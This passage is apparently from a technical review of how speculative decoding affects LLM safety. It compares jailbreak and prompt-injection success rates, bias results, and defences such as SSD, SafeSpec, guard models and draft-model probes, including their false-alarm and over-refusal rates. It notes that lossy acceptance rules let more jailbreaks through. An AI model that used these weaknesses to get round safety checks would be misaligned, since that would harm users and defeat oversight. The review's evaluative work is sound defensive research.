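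The largest run paired a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 target, compressed to 4 bits, with an 8-billion-parameter draft model. The system refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests, and the safety score varied by at most 0.36 points across draft lengths of 1, 3, 5, 8 and 12 tokens. Kadadekar never ran the target alone, so these results cannot show whether the draft model changed the target's refusal rate.

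The 83.9% is also less certain than its reported confidence interval suggests. Kadadekar gives a 95% interval of 80.9% to 86.4%, based on 700 answers, but those answers came from the same 100 requests under seven settings, so they are not independent. With 100 independent answers, the interval would run from about 76% to 90%.

### Did the study test a lossy rule?

Half of the runs on the full set of prompts used vLLM's "probabilistic" setting. Kadadekar describes these runs as tests of typical acceptance, but the setting appears to be exact, and vLLM's documentation lists no option for typical acceptance.

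The missing draft probabilities that bedeks found in this mode could not have affected these runs. When every request is at temperature zero, the vLLM code returns the target model's top tokens before it reaches the part that uses draft probabilities. Kadadekar's two settings therefore appear to have used the same greedy check.

The results fit this reading. In the harmful-draft run, the safety score on the full set of prompts was 37.29% under both settings, and in the 70-billion-parameter run it was 36.32% under both. Identical scores don't prove that the code was the same, since a real typical-acceptance rule could also choose the top token every time at temperature zero. In the main "probabilistic" runs, only two to four of the 953 scores in each pair differed from the target model's. Kadadekar reports that these differences were not statistically significant, but the test cannot reach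 the usual 5% threshold with fewer than six changes, so the small number of changes is more useful than the significance result.

Kadadekar argues that both acceptance rules are nearly equivalent to exact matching at temperature zero, so neither could let unsafe drafts through. The same cannot be assumed of all lossy rules, because the six that Zhang and colleagues tested, also at temperature zero, let through on average two to four times as many jailbreaks as the target models did alone.

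### A second measurement, with attacks

Zhang and colleagues used the exact rule as a baseline, so they also measured safety under it directly. Run alone, their draft models stopped few jailbreaks. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped 19.5%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model stopped 10.5%.

The table gives their results as percentages of successful attacks, out of 200 for each test.

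| | Draft alone | Target alone | Exact speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.5% | 8.5% | 16% |
| Prompt injections, Qwen3-8B | 97% | 18% | 25% |
| Prompt injections, Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 17% | 18% |

All four results are much closer to the target model's than to the draft model's, but two are further from the target's than one would expect from Kadadekar's study. The Llama system let through about 15 more jailbreaks than its target alone, so at least 7.5% of the answers must have changed from safe to unsafe. In Kadadekar's strict runs, only 0.7% of safety scores changed in either direction.

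Differences in the experiments may partly explain this. Zhang and colleagues processed 32 requests at a time, which gives rounding more chances to vary. Jailbreaks may also leave a model closer to the border between refusing and complying than AdvBench's direct requests do. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, which adds some inconsistency.

But rounding and inconsistent judging should turn unsafe answers into safe ones about as often as the reverse. For Llama, roughly 17 jailbreaks succeeded against the target alone and 32 against the accelerated system. If no jailbreak succeeded in both runs, 49 answers changed, and random changes would produce an imbalance this large about 5% of the time. That probability is lower if some jailbreaks succeeded in both, because fewer answers then changed. Since this was the largest of four safety differences, chance could still explain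 it, but so could a small software error.

The ordinary tests are inconclusive. With the exact rule, the two systems solved about four and three fewer of the 164 programming problems than their target models did alone. On the 200 mathematics problems, Qwen's score was unchanged and Llama's was about two problems lower. Running the target models alone a second time, in batches of the same size, would show how much the scores vary without a draft model. Comparing each system's answers with its target model's, token by token, would show whether they first differ where two tokens were almost equally likely, as they should if rounding is the cause.

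### Bias

There is less evidence on bias. In Kadadekar's study, the 198 BBQ prompts produced identical text with the original and the harmful draft model, so swapping the drafts could not have changed the bias score. This result, too, covers only temperature zero.

The most relevant study of bias in accelerated models did not test speculative decoding. In *The Impact of Inference Acceleration on Bias of LLMs*, Kirsten, Habernal and colleagues (2024) tested quantisation and pruning on three models with six measures of bias. They included only methods that approximate a model's outputs, and excluded speculative decoding because its outputs are often the same as the original model's. The study is therefore not evidence that speculative decoding is safe.

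The effects of the approximate methods were hard to predict. AWQ, a 4-bit compression method, made Mistral 7B agree with stereotypes significantly more often but did not have this effect on either Llama model. In one example, Mistral was asked whether a man, a woman or a non-binary person should get a backstage pass. The original model replied that the choice should not depend on gender, but the compressed version chose the non-binary person.

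Some of the tests that Kirsten and colleagues used would not work for speculative decoding. One compares the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no" for applicants of different ages, genders and races. Those probabilities come directly from the target model, so the test would not detect an acceptance rule that distorts which tokens are chosen. Their backstage-pass test and one of their stereotype tests score generated text instead, and both have versions that sample at temperature 1. Either could be used to compare a target model with its accelerated version.

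### Temperatures above zero

Kadadekar notes that the worry about unsafe draft models is strongest above temperature zero, but leaves that case to future work. vLLM uses separate code for sampling, which greedy (temperature-zero) tests never run. WoosukKwon (2025) fixed a bug in which vLLM ignored the draft probabilities. The bug occurred only above temperature zero, so tests like Kadadekar's could not have detected it or a more serious fault in the same code.

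Kadadekar searched the main papers on speculative decoding and the test suites of the leading serving programs, and found only one source that reported safety scores with and without a draft model. That source concerned a method designed to alter safety behaviour. The closest evidence for sampling is therefore indirect, such as Chordiya's comparison of token counts at temperature 1, which used ordinary prompts.

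Repeating the harmful-draft experiment at temperature 1 would be a much stronger test, because the two draft models behave very differently. Suppose a fault made 5% of answers follow the draft model instead of the target. Replacing the original draft model, which refuses 93% of the time, with one that refuses 2% of the time would then lower the system's refusal rate by about 4.6 percentage points. About 1,300 independent answers with each draft model would give an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Comparing the system using the original draft model with the target alone would be far less sensitive. The original draft model's refusal rate is only 14 points above the target's 79%, so the same fault would raise the system's rate by only 0.7 points.

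## Can speculative decoding be used to make a model safer?

Exact speculative decoding cannot make a model safer, because training the draft model to be safer changes only the speed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, trained a 125-million-parameter draft model on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers and left the 6.7-billion-parameter target model unchanged. Under the standard acceptance rule, the acceptance rate fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Developers have to change the output distribution deliberately if they want a safer draft model to affect the answers.

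The theorem shows that speculative decoding preserves the target model's behaviour, which may itself be unsafe. This is consistent with the statement in *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that speculative inference "provides no inherent safety guarantees". The paper's measurements also fit the theorem. Averaged over seven kinds of jailbreak, attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded 65% of the time, whether the model ran alone or with exact speculative decoding. For a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the averages were 51% alone and 50% with a draft model.

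### Exact decoding of a different target

One option is to define a safer distribution and sample from it exactly. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, start with a large model that has only learned to predict text, and two versions of a small model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. For each token, they multiply the large model's probability by the fine-tuned small model's probability, divide by the original small model's probability, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If fine-tuning tripled the small model's probability for "Sorry", the large model's probability for "Sorry" also triples before rescaling.

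The fine-tuned small model can then draft for this combined distribution. Mitchell and colleagues report a speedup of nearly 2.5 times without any change to the samples from the combined distribution, though these differ from what the large model would produce alone.

Li and colleagues aim for a similar combination with a modified acceptance rule. Let q₀ be the draft model's distribution before preference training and q₁ its distribution afterwards. The trained draft model proposes a token, and the software keeps it with probability min(1, p/q₀). After a rejection, the software draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, q₁ × (p/q₀ − 1)).

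At a single position, this gives the intended result only if p × q₁/q₀ sums to 1 across all tokens. Suppose the target model gives "Sorry" a probability of 30% and "Sure" 70%, and preference training changes the draft model's probabilities from 50% each to 90% for "Sorry" and 10% for "Sure". The intended probability of "Sorry" is then 0.54/(0.54 + 0.14), or 79%. The rule produces only 54%, because it rejects 40% of the "Sorry" drafts and replaces them all with "Sure".

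In the experiment with the 6.7-billion-parameter target, a separate model's rating of the answers rose from 3.21 to 3.88. But the rating fell to 2.00 with ordinary speculative decoding, which should have left it at 3.21. A gain of 0.67 in a single run is therefore weak evidence.

### How Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding works

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to refuse even after an answer has begun harmfully. Their method, *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD), uses it as both draft model and safety expert for a larger model with the same vocabulary. SSD mixes the two models' distributions and varies the mixture according to how well the models agree.

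The small model drafts three tokens per round. To check them, the software gives each allowed token a score of

p + α(q − p),

where α sets the small model's influence. The software then checks the draft by exact matching, but it picks each token using these combined scores instead of the target model's distribution.

Generation starts in the *intersection* scheme, which favours the large model. This scheme allows only tokens near the top of both models' lists, extending the lists until they share at least ten. If none of the large model's top few tokens is among those shared, the software uses the large model's top ten instead. For the Llama 2 targets, α is 0.3, so the score is 0.7p + 0.3q.

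After every seven tokens, the software calculates the *match ratio*, the share of those tokens that the small model drafted and the combined distribution confirmed. On harmless requests both models tend to help, so the ratio is high. On a jailbreak, the large model may comply while the small one refuses, which lowers it. The starting threshold is 0.6, so four or fewer matches out of seven count as a sign of risk. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has this comparison the wrong way round, but the text and diagram agree on it.)

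A low ratio switches the software to the *union* scheme, which allows the top ten tokens from either model and raises α to 0.8. The small model can then introduce a refusal that the large model ranks too low for the intersection scheme to allow. A high ratio switches the software back to the intersection scheme. While the scheme stays the same, the threshold gradually falls, because the two models' predictions match more often as an answer gets longer.

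Suppose that partway through a harmful answer the large model assigns 80% to "First" and 15% to "Sorry", while the small model assigns them 4% and 90%. In the intersection scheme "First" scores 0.57 and "Sorry" 0.38, so greedy decoding continues the answer. In the union scheme "First" scores 0.19 and "Sorry" 0.75, so the system starts to refuse. Mixing helps here because the small model is safer, whereas the same kind of mixing made the output less safe under the lossy rules built for speed, discussed earlier.

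### What SSD achieved

The main test used 330 harmful requests, each with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer already written. Another language model judged the results. The table gives the 20-token results and scores on school mathematics. "Retrained" means the researchers gave the large model the safety training they otherwise gave only to the small one.

| Target model | Harmful answers: alone | Retrained | SSD | Mathematics: alone | Retrained | SSD |
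|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 15.9 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32.4% | not tested | 5.5% | 32.3 | not tested | 26.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 24.6 | 11.0 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 81.8 | 10.3 | 75.2 |

SSD removed most of the harmful answers in every case, but lowered mathematics scores by about two to seven points. Retraining was safer than SSD on two of the three models where the researchers tried it, but it lowered Llama 3.1's mathematics score from 81.8 to 10.3. That drop suggests a poor training recipe rather than an unavoidable effect of making the model safer.

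Three other kinds of jailbreak, each tested with 50 requests, succeeded against Vicuna 80%, 86% and 58% of the time without a defence, and 18%, 10% and 8% of the time with SSD. Retraining reduced these rates to 2% or less. Wang and colleagues suggest that SSD did worse here because TinyLlama and Vicuna have different conversational styles.

SSD added few needless refusals in the one model tested for them. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 2 7B refused 20.0% on its own, 20.8% with SSD and 29.6% after retraining.

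SSD ran 1.09 times as fast as ordinary decoding on Vicuna, 1.12 times on Llama 2 7B and 1.41 times on Llama 2 13B. The researchers did not compare it with exact speculative decoding, which would be the right baseline for an operator who already uses a draft model. The results therefore don't show how much speed such an operator would give up for the added safety.

### How SafeSpec works

SafeSpec adds a safety check to the target model instead of relying on a safer draft model. It builds on SpecReason, a lossy method in which the draft model writes a whole reasoning step and the target model rates it from 0 to 9. SafeSpec accepts only steps rated 9. The accepted text keeps the draft model's wording, so the output distribution differs from the target model's even when the safety check flags nothing.

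The check is a small classifier, or *safety head*, which reads the target model's internal state at the last token of each proposed step and gives a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The target model already processes that token to rate the step, so the check needs no extra pass. The head has about 13 million parameters for Qwen3-32B and 33 million for the DeepSeek model.

If the score is at least 0.4, the software goes on to the quality rating, and the target model rewrites any step rated below 9. If the score is lower, the software does the following:

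1. It deletes the proposed step and returns to the text before it.
2. It inserts a reminder to check whether the text is harmful and, if so, to end with a refusal.
3. The draft model writes 20 alternative steps.
4. The safety head scores them all, and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

A limit on retries prevents endless loops.

The design assumes that a jailbreak makes safe continuations unlikely but not impossible. If each alternative has probability s of being safe, the chance that at least one of K is safe is 1 − (1 − s)^K. With s = 0.05, that chance is 5% for one alternative and 64% for 20. If the reminder raises s to 0.20, the chance with 20 alternatives is 99%. In tests on Qwen3-32B, jailbreaks succeeded 44% of the time without the reminder, 27% with only one alternative, and 7% with the full method.

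In this formula, "safe" means the head gives a passing score, and the head can be wrong. Xu and colleagues trained it on labels from another safety model, Qwen3Guard, so it may have learned that model's mistakes. Choosing the highest of 20 scores also favours any harmful step that the head wrongly rates as very safe.

### What SafeSpec achieved

The draft models had 1.7 billion parameters for Qwen and 8 billion for DeepSeek. Speeds are relative to the target model alone and averaged over the mathematics and science tests.

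| | Jailbreaks that succeed | XSTest refusals | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 65% | 1% | 98% | 79% | 58% | 1.00 |
| Exact speculative decoding | 65% | 1% | 97% | 78% | 55% | 1.38 |
| SpecReason | 67% | 8% | 93% | 76% | 53% | 2.14 |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 96% | 78% | 52% | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek 70B alone | 51% | 3% | 98% | 64% | 62% | 1.00 |
| Exact speculative decoding | 50% | 5% | 94% | 65% | 60% | 1.70 |
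| SpecReason | 57% | 0% | 90% | 62% | 60% | 1.81 |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 12% | 90% | 61% | 61% | 1.76 |

The paper's abstract describes the Qwen result as a 15% reduction in successful attacks. This is the percentage-point difference from the best rival defence, SecDecoding, which allowed 22% of attacks to succeed. Compared with the undefended model, the reduction is 58 points.

The head's training data included one of the seven kinds of jailbreak, though with different requests. Excluding that kind from SafeSpec's average raises the average only to about 8% for both models, so the head generalised to the other six.

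SafeSpec was faster than exact speculative decoding on ordinary tasks, but the extra speed came from SpecReason's looser checking. The safety check reduced speed by only 3% to 4%. Under attack, SafeSpec triggered the recovery procedure 3.81 times per prompt and ran at 0.87 times the speed of Qwen3-32B alone.

The DeepSeek model's score on GSM8K fell by eight points, which is too much for Xu and colleagues to call the loss of accuracy negligible. SpecReason's score fell by the same amount, so the safety check probably didn't cause the drop.

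The head's rate of false alarms is unclear. When the software refused outright at the first alarm, Qwen3-32B refused 73% of XSTest requests, but the paper reports an average of only 0.32 alarms per request under the full method. Both versions behave identically until the first alarm, so these figures cannot both be right if the settings were the same.

A simpler defence is to have a separate guard model read the finished answer and replace it with a fixed refusal if it seems unsafe. With a 0.6-billion-parameter guard, jailbreaks succeeded 2% of the time on Qwen and 3% on DeepSeek, less often than with SafeSpec. But the guard refused 22% and 25% of the XSTest requests, about twice as many as SafeSpec. A larger guard might make fewer mistakes but would use more compute.

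### What the operator gives up

Safety evaluations of the target model no longer apply to either system. The operator has to test the whole combination, with its thresholds, and retest it after changing any part, including the draft model.

With SSD, the small model's own safety also matters. When Kadadekar swapped in a harmful draft model under greedy checking, none of the text changed. The same swap in SSD could make many more answers harmful, because the small model supplies 80% of the score in the union scheme. SSD also detects disagreement between the models rather than harm, so if they differ on a harmless request because of style or ability, the software may switch to the union scheme and give the weaker model more control over the answer.

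An operator can avoid these dependencies by safety-training the target model and then using exact speculative decoding. SSD and SafeSpec are more useful to operators who cannot afford that training or find that it damages the model's other abilities.

### Smaller departures from exactness

An operator who already uses a lossy rule for speed can restore some safety by applying the exact rule at the start of each answer. Zhang and colleagues, who measured how lossy rules affect jailbreaks, call this SecureSD. It is meant to match the target model's safety, not exceed it.

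Their retention scores imply that, averaged over six lossy rules, making only the first token exact reduced the jailbreak success rate on Qwen3-8B from 26% to about 7%, close to the target model's 10.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, one exact token reduced the rate only from 34% to 31%, but four reduced it to about 8%, with almost no loss of speed. The number of exact tokens needed therefore depends on the model, and a few may not protect a reasoning model whose refusals depend on tokens much later in the output.

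Operators can also use the draft component for monitoring without affecting the text. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) add a few trained inputs after text that the target model has already checked, run them through the draft component and classify the result. They then discard this computation, so the draft tokens and acceptance rate stay the same. On a multilingual test of prompt safety, these probes matched or beat specialised classifiers with 8 billion parameters. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) uses draft models to assess a prompt before the target model runs.

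If the operator uses exact decoding and replaces flagged answers with a fixed refusal, users see either the target model's answer or that refusal. Mistakes by the monitor can then cause needless refusals but cannot raise the rate of harmful answers above the target model's.
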